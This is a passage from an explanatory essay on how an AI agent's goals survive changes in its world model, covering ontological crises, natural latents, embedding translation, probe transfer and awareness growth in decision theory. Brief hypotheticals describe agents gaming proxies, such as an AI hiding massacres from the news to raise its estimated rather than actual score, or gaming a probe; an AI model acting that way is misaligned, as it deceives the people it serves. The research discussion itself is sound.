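In Hibbard's main example, the world consists of three on-off switches, s, r and v. At each step, v takes the previous value of r, and r takes the previous value of s. The switch s is on if exactly one of r and v was on at the previous step, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent observes s and v. Its goal is to make one of its actions match "the environment variable that is not observed".

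The agent has to discover that this variable exists. Its observations usually repeat every seven steps. Two switches have only four combinations, too few for a seven-step cycle, so there must be at least one more switch. Hibbard wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. The specification then matches r.

This agent also has a delusion box but chooses not to use it. Its utility depends on knowing the value of r, which it infers from its observations of s. If it blinded itself by using the box, the 1% errors would build up until its estimate of r was no better than a coin toss. Hibbard says that he demonstrates this with examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents. The argument also depends on the randomness, because in a fully predictable world an agent that had learned the rules would lose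 nothing by blinding itself.

Hibbard acknowledges that a specification may match several things in the learned model, or may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking. Either can happen in his own example if the agent's body changes, because the specification uses the phrase "not observed", which depends on the agent's sensors even though the specification mentions no part of the agent. If the agent gained a third sensor that showed r, no variable would be unobserved, and if it instead lost the sensor for v, two would be.

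In the corridor, the description "the cell where the sensor reports 'right end'" matches one cell in the old model and one in the new. With the new sensor, that description matches no cells, while "an end of the corridor" matches two. Hibbard's method is no better than de Blanc's at choosing between the two, but a program that finds both matches can stop and report them, whereas a search that returns the first good φ doesn't show that there was another. A picture of a red door at the right end would solve the problem if the robot had a camera.

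For the temperature agent, the description "the average energy of the moving atoms" matches nothing in a model without atoms. A description of what temperature does is more likely to match something. "The quantity that evens out when two things touch" fits temperature in both classical and quantum physics. But it can also fit pressure, which evens out between two connected tanks of gas, so the designer would need a more specific description.

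All this assumes a model that a program can search. Hibbard uses dynamic Bayesian networks, which represent the world as variables that influence one another over time. *Ontology identification* suggests the same kind of network as one way to make models readable, but warns that the simplest network might simulate some other program, with the objects of interest hidden inside that program. Researchers studying natural latents try to establish when two models must contain matching variables.

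### An agent that never leaves its first model

One could also argue that an agent doesn't have to face a crisis at all. Suppose its designers write its goal and initial beliefs in the same terms, so that every hypothesis it can consider is about, say, atoms. The agent then never adopts a model in which its goal is undefined. When it meets facts that don't fit, it either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to represent them in the terms it has.

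The corridor robot can do both. Suppose it can consider only corridors with four cells. If it also believes that its motors never fail, then walking right three times from the left end and not arriving is impossible, and its rule for updating beliefs would have to divide by zero. If it believes that each move has a 1% chance of failing, it can put the extra step down to a failure. The chance of one such failure on a given crossing is

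3 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.03

so after ten crossings, all with an extra step, it has seen something with a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁶. If it had given even one chance in a million to the idea that something jams the motor once on every crossing, it would now believe that. It would be wrong about the corridor, but it would keep pressing "right" until the sensor reported "right end", which is what its designers wanted.

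*Ontology identification* imagines a version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms and aims to make as much diamond as possible. It knows how light in each such universe would reach its webcam. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. It then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer. It is unclear what it would do, but it has no reason to care about the diamonds that people can see.

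The temperature agent would likewise take the room for a simulation, and its goal would refer to real atoms somewhere outside. Its utility function is always defined, so the reply is right that there is no crisis in de Blanc's sense. But "atoms" no longer refers to the matter in the room, so the agent may let the room freeze. *Ontology identification* adds that nobody could distinguish this agent from one that believes in quantum physics and is indifferent to everything made of quantum matter.

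A fixed model makes the mirror-image problem easier to see. After engineers change its body, a robot that keeps its original model of a corridor, with a left and a right, is uncertain whether X means left or right, but doesn't have to choose between two translations of its goal. If it gives each meaning a probability of one half, both ends have an expected utility of one half. Learning which is correct is useful to it, so it has a reason to ask, provided that its designers allowed it to be uncertain about the wiring of its own motors. It also has to be able to recognize someone to ask. If it defines a person as "a thing made of classical atoms", it could stop recognizing anyone as a person after learning quantum physics.

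## Goals about things that exist only in a model

In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, which is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. An agent that never leaves its first model may end up caring only about atoms that exist in that model, while one that adopts a new model has to work out what its old goal refers to there, which can be hard even if the goal once looked exact.

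*Ontology identification* imagines a model that stores each atom as a type number, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is type 6, so the programmers can write

utility = number of type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four type-6 atoms

The agent then learns nuclear physics and rebuilds its model out of protons, neutrons and electrons. The new model has no type-6 entries, so the utility is zero whatever the agent does and however many diamonds exist.

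The common-sense fix is to count nuclei with six protons instead. *Ontology identification* calls this step "utility rebinding" and gives no general formula for it. De Blanc's map φ is an attempt at such a formula, but it applies only to models small enough that their states can be listed one by one.

The agent could run into this problem without discovering any new physics. A practical agent could not track every atom, so it would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and atoms when doing chemistry. It might drop its list of atoms as soon as it found a more compact way to represent a crystal.

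The programmers could instead write a program that recognises diamond by its structure, much as Hibbard's agent searches its model for a match, and run it again whenever the agent's model changes. In a nuclear model, the program might look for clusters of six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, each linked to four similar clusters in a tetrahedron. This works only if the programmers can guess how the next model will represent carbon. The program would also leave out carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, even though nobody decided to exclude it. Another option is to define diamond as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but cameras and lamps also help cause them.

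### Rescuing a goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y should by default replace X in the goal.

The essay describes people who want the world to be warm for its own sake, not only so that they feel warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Arbital recommends that these people conclude that the motion is warmth, rather than that warmth does not exist and what they wanted was never possible. A sock, similarly, is still a sock after someone notices that it is made of threads. If they preferred a warm summer to a cold winter before the discovery, they should still prefer it afterwards.

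Heat is an easy case because particle motion does everything that heat did in the old model. It spreads from hot things to cold things through collisions, and it shakes ice apart into water. The role description "whatever now does the job of heat" therefore picks out one thing in the new model.

The default is much less helpful when several things in the new model fit. Suppose these people also counted the heat of chili peppers as warmth. In the new model, a fire's heat is particle motion, while a pepper's comes from a chemical that sets off heat-sensing nerves. The goal could now refer to the motion, to both the motion and the chemical, or to the firing of the nerves, which fires and peppers both cause. People who value the motion will light fires, but those who value the firing of the nerves might do better with a drug. Arbital says that such rescues are more complicated and gives no rule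 for them.

Looking for the closest match can also go wrong if the old theory was mistaken. People once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. If they had concluded that caloric was what made warmth good, the closest match in modern physics might be electricity. Instead, Arbital suggests rescuing the liking for warmth that came before the theory. A person can do this, but a diamond maximiser has only its written goal, and any earlier liking for diamonds belonged to its designers.

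An agent also does not have to accept a rescue to be consistent. Whether it stops valuing warmth altogether or comes to value particle motion, it will not want to reverse the change. Arbital's argument therefore appeals to the intuitions of someone who has not yet decided between these outcomes.

### The pointers problem

A rescue works only if the new model contains something that matches the old concept. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth questioned whether it always does. Suppose a man wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI trying to help him has nothing to make happy.

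The ghosts are an extreme case of a latent variable, which is a quantity in a model that someone infers and does not observe directly. In more ordinary cases, people infer a tree from patches of colour, or infer from a smile that someone is happy. Most of what people want concerns latent variables. A person's utility is u(X), where X includes latent variables from that person's own model. The person can't calculate u(X), only its expected value, E[u(X)].

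The difference matters if an AI is trying to learn what someone wants. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low if news photographs show mass graves, but doesn't notice massacres that appear in none of the pictures. The AI concludes that the person wants massacres kept out of the news. Doing so would raise E[u(X)] without improving u(X).

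To aim at u(X), the AI needs values for X. It could take them from the person's model or from its own, but neither is satisfactory. The person's model may predict badly or be unable to represent what the AI can do, just as a medieval farmer's model can't represent genetic engineering. The AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the person's variables.

Some goals can't be inferred from people's behavior either. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living a happy life. If this person can't do anything to affect the friend, their actions won't reveal the hope, and inverse reinforcement learning couldn't infer it from any number of demonstrations.

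Wentworth does not think every concept is like a ghost. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a radically different model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others. So a concept that helps predict one part of the world from another may have a counterpart in other good models.

### When another model must contain the same variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same world. They agree on the probabilities of certain observations and on how to divide those observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, A in Alice's model and B in Bob's.

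The theorem uses two conditions. For Alice's latent, they are:

1. *Mediation.* Once A is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A).
2. *Redundancy.* Each part alone is enough to work out A, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and their latents, A and B, both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can be sure A is a function of B, whichever such latent Bob uses, if and only if A is natural.

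The proof of the "if" half starts by fixing Bob's latent B at some value b. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal A, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. A therefore has only one possible value for each b, which makes it a function of B.

To prove the "only if" half, suppose A is a function of every latent that Bob might use. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. So A must be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

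If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other, so the agents have the same variable under different names.

The theorem implies that Alice's utility U(A) can be written as U(g(B)) in Bob's model, where g is the function that turns B into A. For this one variable, g serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ. The mirror-image problem cannot arise, because the agents' shared observations determine g. But the theorem doesn't help the corridor robot after engineers replace its sensor, because its old and new models describe different observations.

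### A coin and a gas

Most real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias (probability of heads) 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 seems equally likely.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because if a coin is known to land heads 70% of the time, the first run gives no further information about the second. The bias satisfies redundancy roughly, because either run alone will usually give the bias of such a coin to within 0.03. Bob's model might leave out the bias and record only the number of heads in the first run. The two runs are also independent given that number, and Alice could use it to work out the bias to within about 0.03.

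Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a cruder quantity, the median of the first run, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. The first run determines this majority exactly. The second run leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, where the result of a fair toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. In general, if mediation holds to within ε₁ bits and redundancy to within ε₂, the mediating latent determines the redundant one to within

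ε₁ + 2ε₂

bits. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, so the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. (The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.) Nearly all of it comes from the 6% or so of coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half, for which a run could easily go either way.

Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples of an approximately natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, any small region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the exact state of one region gives almost no information about the state of another some distance away.

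This is encouraging for de Blanc's temperature agent, whose goal lost its meaning when quantum physics replaced classical atoms. But the theorem requires the two models to agree on the observations. If X₁ and X₂ are the positions and speeds of classical atoms, the theorem doesn't apply, because the quantum model contains no such things. It could apply if X₁ and X₂ were the readings of instruments in two parts of the room, since both models predict those.

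### Concepts and agents outside the theorem

Many things that people care about fail the redundancy condition. Neither of two separate sets of observations would reveal the happiness of the vanished friend. Ghosts fail the condition too. If a believer and a sceptic predict the same observations, and the sceptic's model explains them without ghosts, then the ghosts' happiness cannot be a natural latent. The theorem is therefore most useful for concepts that leave plenty of evidence in many places, and these are probably the easiest cases of the pointers problem.

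The other agent's model can also contain too little information. If Bob records only whether heads or tails came up more often, he can't recover the bias, since a majority of heads fits any bias well above one half. The theorem doesn't apply here, because knowing the majority does not make the two runs independent.

Agents that attend to different parts of the world may share no observations to which the theorem could apply. Even agents that share all their observations have to divide them in the same way for the theorem to apply. The coin's bias is roughly natural when 2,000 flips are divided into two runs of 1,000, but not when they are divided into single flips, because one flip gives very little information about the bias.

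The error bounds are averages over what the models expect to happen. An average error of 0.12 bits is small, but when a coin is very close to fair, the majority is almost completely uncertain. An agent that pursues its goal hard may steer the world into unusual states, where a translation with a low average error could still be badly wrong.

Finally, the theorem shows that the function g exists but does not identify it. As Wentworth and Lorell say, agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

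*A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for reusing the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and rarely covering friendship, loyalty or goodness. These last three are closer to what people would want an AI to care about. The essay proposes a standard list of test cases, from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

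In the discussion below the essay, one reader doubted that "chair" is a natural concept. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. The category depends on a human body, and a snake-like robot might have no use for it. The author expects agents with different senses, experiences and goals to form different concepts, but hopes that a few concepts are so useful that nearly every agent will acquire them.

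### Translating between text models

Whether trained networks share concepts is partly an empirical question. *The Pragmascope Idea* proposes training two networks with different architectures on the same data, then trying to translate the internal representation of a concept from one to the other.

Much of the recent work starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 conjecture by Huh and colleagues that well-trained networks converge on a shared representation of the world. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) explains what this would mean for text. A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and passages with similar meanings should get similar lists. If the conjecture is right, the measured similarity of "I love your dog" and "I love my cat" should hardly depend on which model made the embeddings.

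In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version of this. They trained a translator between the embeddings of two models without showing it the same text in both. It received one model's embeddings of a million passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different passages, all from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers.

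The translator had no matching pairs to learn from, so it had to meet several indirect requirements. A discriminator, like the one in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, should be unable to distinguish a translated embedding from a genuine one. An embedding that is translated and then translated back should match the original. Two passages should also be about as similar after translation as they were before.

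Jha and colleagues scored a translation by checking whether its nearest neighbour among the second model's embeddings came from the same text. They used 8,192 candidates for the web passages and the medical records, and 800 for the tweets.

| Translation | Web passages | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to GTR | 91% | 95% | 12% |
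| GTR to E5 | 84% | 53% | 1% |

Guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time with 8,192 candidates. GTE and Stella are an easy pair because both build on BERT, an earlier network, and their embeddings of web passages match as well without translation as with it. In each of the other pairs in the table, the two models build on different networks, and their embeddings match no better than chance without translation.

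The corridor robot could confuse left with right because its corridor was symmetrical, but a cloud of text embeddings evidently has such an irregular shape that it fits another model's cloud in essentially one way. Training does not find this fit reliably, though. For GTE to GTR, removing any one of the main training requirements reduced the accuracy from 91% to zero, and Jha and colleagues had to train from several random starts and keep the best result.

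They also partly tested whether translation preserved meaning. For each translated medical record, they picked the ten nearest of 2,673 disease descriptions and checked whether any was correct. When they translated from Granite to GTE, at least one was correct for 36% of records, compared with 13% without translation and 100% with GTE's own embeddings. The translated embeddings were close to GTE's own on average, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, but much of the medical detail was missing. An objective that depended on the diagnosis would often have received the wrong one.

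All these models learned from human writing, so the close fit shows that they arrange what people write in similar ways. It gives little information about an agent that learned about the world through other senses. Even for text, translating into the space of CLIP, a model trained partly on images, was harder, and the translations found the right passage at most 35% of the time.

### Moving a direction from one model to another

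Other experiments test what a concept does inside a network. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A direction in the space of hidden states can serve as a probe, which detects whether a concept such as positive sentiment is present. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a direction to the hidden state, which pushes the output towards the concept.

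*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports using a linear map to move steering directions from smaller Llama 3 models into a larger one and between versions of GPT-2. In most cases, the transferred directions had effects similar to those of the originals.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted linear maps between the models on 12,800 neutral passages, then used the maps to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment.

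Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. If the model's own probe scores 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, a transferred probe that keeps 85% scores about 0.89. Transferred steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The maps may have caused some of the loss in steering.

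A transferred probe could be useful in a feature map, which only has to read a situation. But a probe that is accurate on ordinary text may not stay accurate once an agent is trying to get a high score from it. Even within a single model, steering with the best truthfulness probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers.

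Sadeghi and Becker point out that transfer tests what a direction does in the receiving model, not whether the two representations are identical. Another of their concepts, "unknown", shows the difference. It marks questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts. Probes for it transferred even better, keeping 89–96% of their performance, yet the models agreed only moderately on which questions were unknown. This is expected because "unknown" means unknown to a particular model, much as "not observed" in Hibbard's example depended on the agent's sensors. An objective that used "unknown" would need to specify whose knowledge it referred to.

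Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, extended the comparison to vision. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's hidden state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, and tested it on others. A rotation preserves angles, so it can work only if the words have similar relative positions in both models.

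In their later layers, 23 language models from five families arranged words in similar ways. The average similarity was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and shuffled words scored 0.002. The vectors that the models use to score words at the output had a similarity of 0.64, so the layers before them contributed only part of the agreement.

In one test, Murphy and Brostow took the directions for two objects, such as "elephant" and "dog", from a language model and calculated the difference between them. They rotated this difference into a second model, which answers questions about images, and added it to one half of a picture that showed a dog on each side. In 92% of cases, the second model reported the new object only in that half.

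The receiving model had been trained on text as well as images, so a further test used image classifiers trained without text. A rotated word direction multiplied the odds of the matching class by about 20, but on a logarithmic scale this effect was 23% as strong as that of the classifier's own direction. About two thirds of the effect was not specific to the class, because the odds of closely related classes rose too.

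Although these classifiers were not trained on text, people had chosen the 1,000 categories they learned. Vision models trained without such labels did not align with language models in this test, but they did when Murphy and Brostow compared the models' hidden states directly. The experiment is good evidence that networks trained on human categories arrange them in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that a network would find those categories by itself.

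### Different lists of features for one network

Two models can have the same geometry and still divide it into different categories. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that even a single network's geometry can be divided in different ways.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a long dictionary. Many of the features make sense to people, such as one that is active when the text mentions Einstein. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would be canonical, which Leask and colleagues define as having features that are unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller ones. Someone writing an objective in terms of those features could then have some confidence that they were the network's real categories.

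Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 Small, along with two for Gemma 2. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one reconstructed the hidden state more accurately. Some features improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there.

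However, some features in larger dictionaries were combinations of features from smaller ones rather than finer detail. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the features themselves, it broke the "Einstein" feature down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

They explain why with an example of nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe them all with six features, such as "blue" and "square", using two for each object. A dictionary with room for nine features can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one for each object. Training penalises using many features at once, so it favours the nine combined features, although the network and the positions of the nine objects in its hidden state are the same in both cases.

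This tests categories more directly than the translation experiments do, but it tests only one tool. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical features exist, and another method might find them. Until one does, an objective written in terms of features depends on the size of the dictionary. A reward for blue things can refer to a single feature in the small dictionary, but in the large one it has to add up blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. A blue star would then earn no reward until someone added it to the list.

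## Values when categories are split or added

Decision theorists call it awareness growth when an agent conceives of a new possibility, such as a blue star, or learns to draw a new distinction. They ask what a rational agent should keep unchanged when this happens. Most of their answers are about probabilities, but the answers also matter for values.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate two kinds of growth in awareness with a person wondering what film a cinema is showing. She has considered French and German films, and thrillers and comedies. If she realises that the language may be easy or hard to follow, each of her possibilities splits in two, which is called refinement. If she realises that the film could be a drama, she adds a possibility that excludes the old genres, which is called expansion.

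The standard Bayesian rule for learning covers neither case, because it works by ruling possibilities out. Someone who learns that the film isn't German drops the German films and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The rule can't supply a probability for something she had never considered.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed running the rule backwards. When new possibilities appear, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so that for any two of them, A and B,

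P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P is the probability before the change and P⁺ the probability after it. If thrillers had 60% and comedies 40%, and dramas now get 20%, thrillers fall to 48% and comedies to 32%, which is still three to two. The rule does not determine the 20%.

In their theory, a state of the world specifies the consequence of every available act. Two acts with two possible consequences give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, including the original four. Adding a third act instead raises it from four to 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two, one for each possible consequence of the new act. A robot that gets a gripper can perform new acts, so on this account this change to its body refines its description of the world even if it learns nothing else.

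Karni and Vierø assume, as one of their axioms, that the agent still ranks gambles over the old consequences as it did before. In one of their examples, Europeans discover syphilis as a new consequence of a familiar act. The axiom does not specify how bad syphilis is.

Even for probabilities, the rule has counterexamples. In one from Steele and Stefánsson, the person at the cinema thinks its owner is simple-minded, so once she thinks of language difficulty, she expects easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she had thought thrillers and comedies equally likely, and now gives easy language 80%, with thrillers making up 70% of easy films and 30% of hard ones. Her probability for a thriller becomes

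0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The ratio has moved from 1 to about 1.6, and she has done nothing irrational.

A defender of the rule can split this change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of language difficulty, keeping her probability ratios, and then draws an inference from it. Bradley (2022) takes this line in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions* because it separates the effect of noticing a possibility from that of learning about it. Steele and Stefánsson had already called the second step unmotivated, because no new evidence prompts it. Both sides agree on the probabilities she should end up with, so they differ mainly over what the rule should describe.

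### A tenant and a coin

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) raises a harder problem. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assign a 50% probability to the singer being the landlord and 50% to it being Bob, the only tenant you have thought of. Then you realize there may be another tenant.

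In the second case, you are about to see a fair coin toss. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you assign a 50% probability to heads and 50% to the lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on that side instead.

The table gives sensible probabilities for each case if the new possibility gets 20%.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
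| Singer | Landlord 50%, Bob 50% | Landlord 40%, Bob 40%, other tenant 20% | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin | Heads 50%, lion 50% | Heads 50%, lion 30%, Stonehenge 20% | Heads to tails |

The two cases have the same form. "Bob" and "a tenant" were equivalent before the change, as were "lion" and "tails". In either case, keeping both ratios would give the new possibility a probability of zero. But the right answers differ, so the form of the old probabilities can't determine which ratio to keep.

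Mahtani concludes that you already had attitudes to the new possibilities, in the form of dispositions. For example, discovering another tenant in a flat would astonish you if you had stayed there many times, but not on a first visit. Bradley replies that a disposition may be a worthless guide. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to bet at even odds on anything unfamiliar beginning with "q", but that gives them no reason to be 50% confident that quetzals can fly.

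Bradley accepts Mahtani's objection to reverse Bayesianism as "completely sound". He adopts a repair from Joe Roussos, which is to decide which new proposition corresponds to each old one before keeping the ratios. In the flat example, the old "Bob or a tenant" becomes "Bob", and in the coin-toss example, the old "lion or tails" becomes "tails". *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) treats these steps as two separate stages. The first stage plays the same role as de Blanc's map φ, and Bradley admits that it still needs an account of why one correspondence is better than another.

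In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that no special rule is necessary, because all awareness growth is refinement, which ordinary Bayesianism can accommodate. On that view, "drama" was already part of "some other genre". In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew finds that the usual arguments for how to respond to evidence put much weaker constraints on how to respond to new possibilities.

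### One equation for two values

In the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, an agent assigns a desirability, V, to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average over the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If X can be true in two ways that exclude each other, X₁ and X₂, then

V(X) = (P(X₁)V(X₁) + P(X₂)V(X₂)) / (P(X₁) + P(X₂))

Suppose a warehouse robot values "a box is moved" at 10. It then learns to distinguish empty boxes, which are 80% of the total, from boxes containing an animal, which are the other 20%. If it keeps the old value, the new ones must satisfy

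10 = 0.8 × V(empty) + 0.2 × V(animal)

If moving an empty box is worth 12, moving one with an animal in it must be worth 2. But the equation doesn't supply the 12, and many other pairs satisfy it equally well:

| Moving an empty box | Moving a box with an animal |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 15 | −10 |
| 37.5 | −100 |

The robot in the first row is indifferent to animals, while the one in the last row would make great efforts to avoid disturbing them, and both are coherent. If boxes split into ten kinds, the single equation has to cover ten unknown values.

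Adding a category gives even less guidance about the new values than splitting one does. If a robot discovers that a box can also dissolve in the rain, and "dissolved" was never a kind of "moved", then the value of "moved" places no condition on the value of "dissolved".

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, extends a different theory of rational choice to agents whose outcomes, as well as states, can split. He lets the utilities of unaffected outcomes change as long as the gaps between them keep their proportions, so utilities of 0, 5 and 20 could become 10, 20 and 50. This rule doesn't settle what the parts of a split outcome are worth either, because it covers only unaffected outcomes.

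### Whether to keep the old value

The last row of the table casts doubt on the equation. A robot that comes to care a great deal about animals has to value moving empty boxes almost four times as much as before, just to keep the average at 10, which nobody would want.

Bradley argued in an earlier book that when an agent finds its categories too coarse, it has no reason to change its attitude to those coarse categories. This is plausible if the robot learns only that boxes come in two kinds, but much less plausible once it knows that one kind has an animal inside. A designer can hardly introduce the distinction without introducing that fact.

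A better guide is where the 10 came from. Suppose people who knew what was in each box watched 1,000 ordinary moves, 200 of them with an animal inside, and rated the results at 10 on average. The old value already takes the animals into account, so the robot should keep it. If the designers kept the individual ratings, they can also sort them by type of box and average each group to get the two new values.

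Suppose instead that a designer chose 10 while picturing empty boxes. The 10 then belongs to moving an empty box, and the animals have no value yet. If the designer now sets theirs at −100, the value of moving a box without knowing what is inside becomes

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12

and the robot should stop moving boxes until it can check them. The first history resembles the coin, where the old category covers both kinds, and the second resembles the flat, where it covers only one. A robot that has stored only the number 10 can't tell which history is its own.

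Even a well-founded average depends on the mix of boxes. If moving a box is worth 12 when it holds no animals and 2 when it does, the average falls from 10 to 7 as the share of boxes with animals rises from a fifth to a half. An objective that stores one number for "a box is moved" therefore assumes a particular warehouse's mix of boxes, though its wording doesn't show this.

The distinction can also be useful when the average stays at 10. Suppose leaving a box where it is has a value of 5. A robot that can't tell the boxes apart moves them all and averages 10. One that can tell them apart moves the empty ones, leaves the others, and averages

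0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 10.6

### Deferring to a better-informed self

An agent may suspect in advance that its categories are too coarse. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, discuss someone who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to matter in ways she can't yet describe. They include in her decision a catch-all event that means roughly "something I haven't thought of".

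Her preferences can reveal how much the catch-all matters to her. Suppose the circumstances she can list have a total probability of 90%, and in each of them she considers having a child 10 points better than remaining childless. Overall, though, she considers it 1 point worse. The difference d in the remaining 10% must satisfy

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × d = −1

so d is −100. This shows that her preferences are consistent, but not whether −100 is a reasonable figure.

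To arrive at a figure, Steele and Stefánsson propose that she defer to a future self who is more aware but otherwise the same. If she doesn't know how that self will value an outcome, she should take the average over the possibilities:

present value = Σ (probability of each future valuation) × (value it gives the outcome)

This simple form assumes that she doesn't expect her probabilities for the events to change as well.

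The robot could use the same rule before it learns to tell boxes apart. If it assigns a 90% probability to moving a box having a future value of 10, and a 10% probability to that value being −50, then moving the box has a present value of 9 − 5 = 4. Leaving the box alone is worth 5, so the robot should do that. This caution is sensible, and it doesn't require the robot to know what might be inside.

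However, the rule works only if the future self has good values. A person's values may come from experience, but a robot's come from whatever procedure its designers wrote for assigning values when a category splits. If that procedure always preserves the old average, every future self will value moving a box at 10, and the robot will have no reason to be cautious now.

### Valuing events instead of worlds

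In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) used Jeffrey's approach to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a utility function assigns each world a number that a program could compute. This view leads to ontological crises, in which a new model leaves a goal undefined.

If an agent describes the world as a list of quarks and cares about beauty, its utility function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks. When physicists replace quarks with something else in their theories, someone has to rebuild the detector.

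Demski discusses a version of Jeffrey's theory, known as Jeffrey-Bolker, in which the agent values events directly. "A box is moved" is an event, and so is "a box with an animal in it is moved". Every event may be divisible into more specific ones, in which case there are no complete worlds. Tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from experience. The values only have to satisfy the averaging rule.

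This lets the agent keep valuing "a box is moved" at 10 when a new theory of physics introduces it to quarks. It can treat facts about quarks as finer divisions of events it already cares about.

Demski also drops the requirement that a program be able to compute the utility of a whole world. In his example, pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that searched an endless history for the first press would never stop if there was none, but an agent only needs a probability that it will press the button.

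Suppose the agent starts with a 50% chance of never pressing, 25% of pressing on the first day, 12.5% on the second, and so on, halving each time. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the chance of never pressing rises to two thirds and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days, the chance is 80% and the expected utility is −6. Pressing at once is worth 10, so the agent presses.

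When delay has some benefit, the result may be worse. Demski would prefer to base his account on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one can't yet settle. He concedes that an agent under that account could put off pressing forever while coherently believing it would eventually press.

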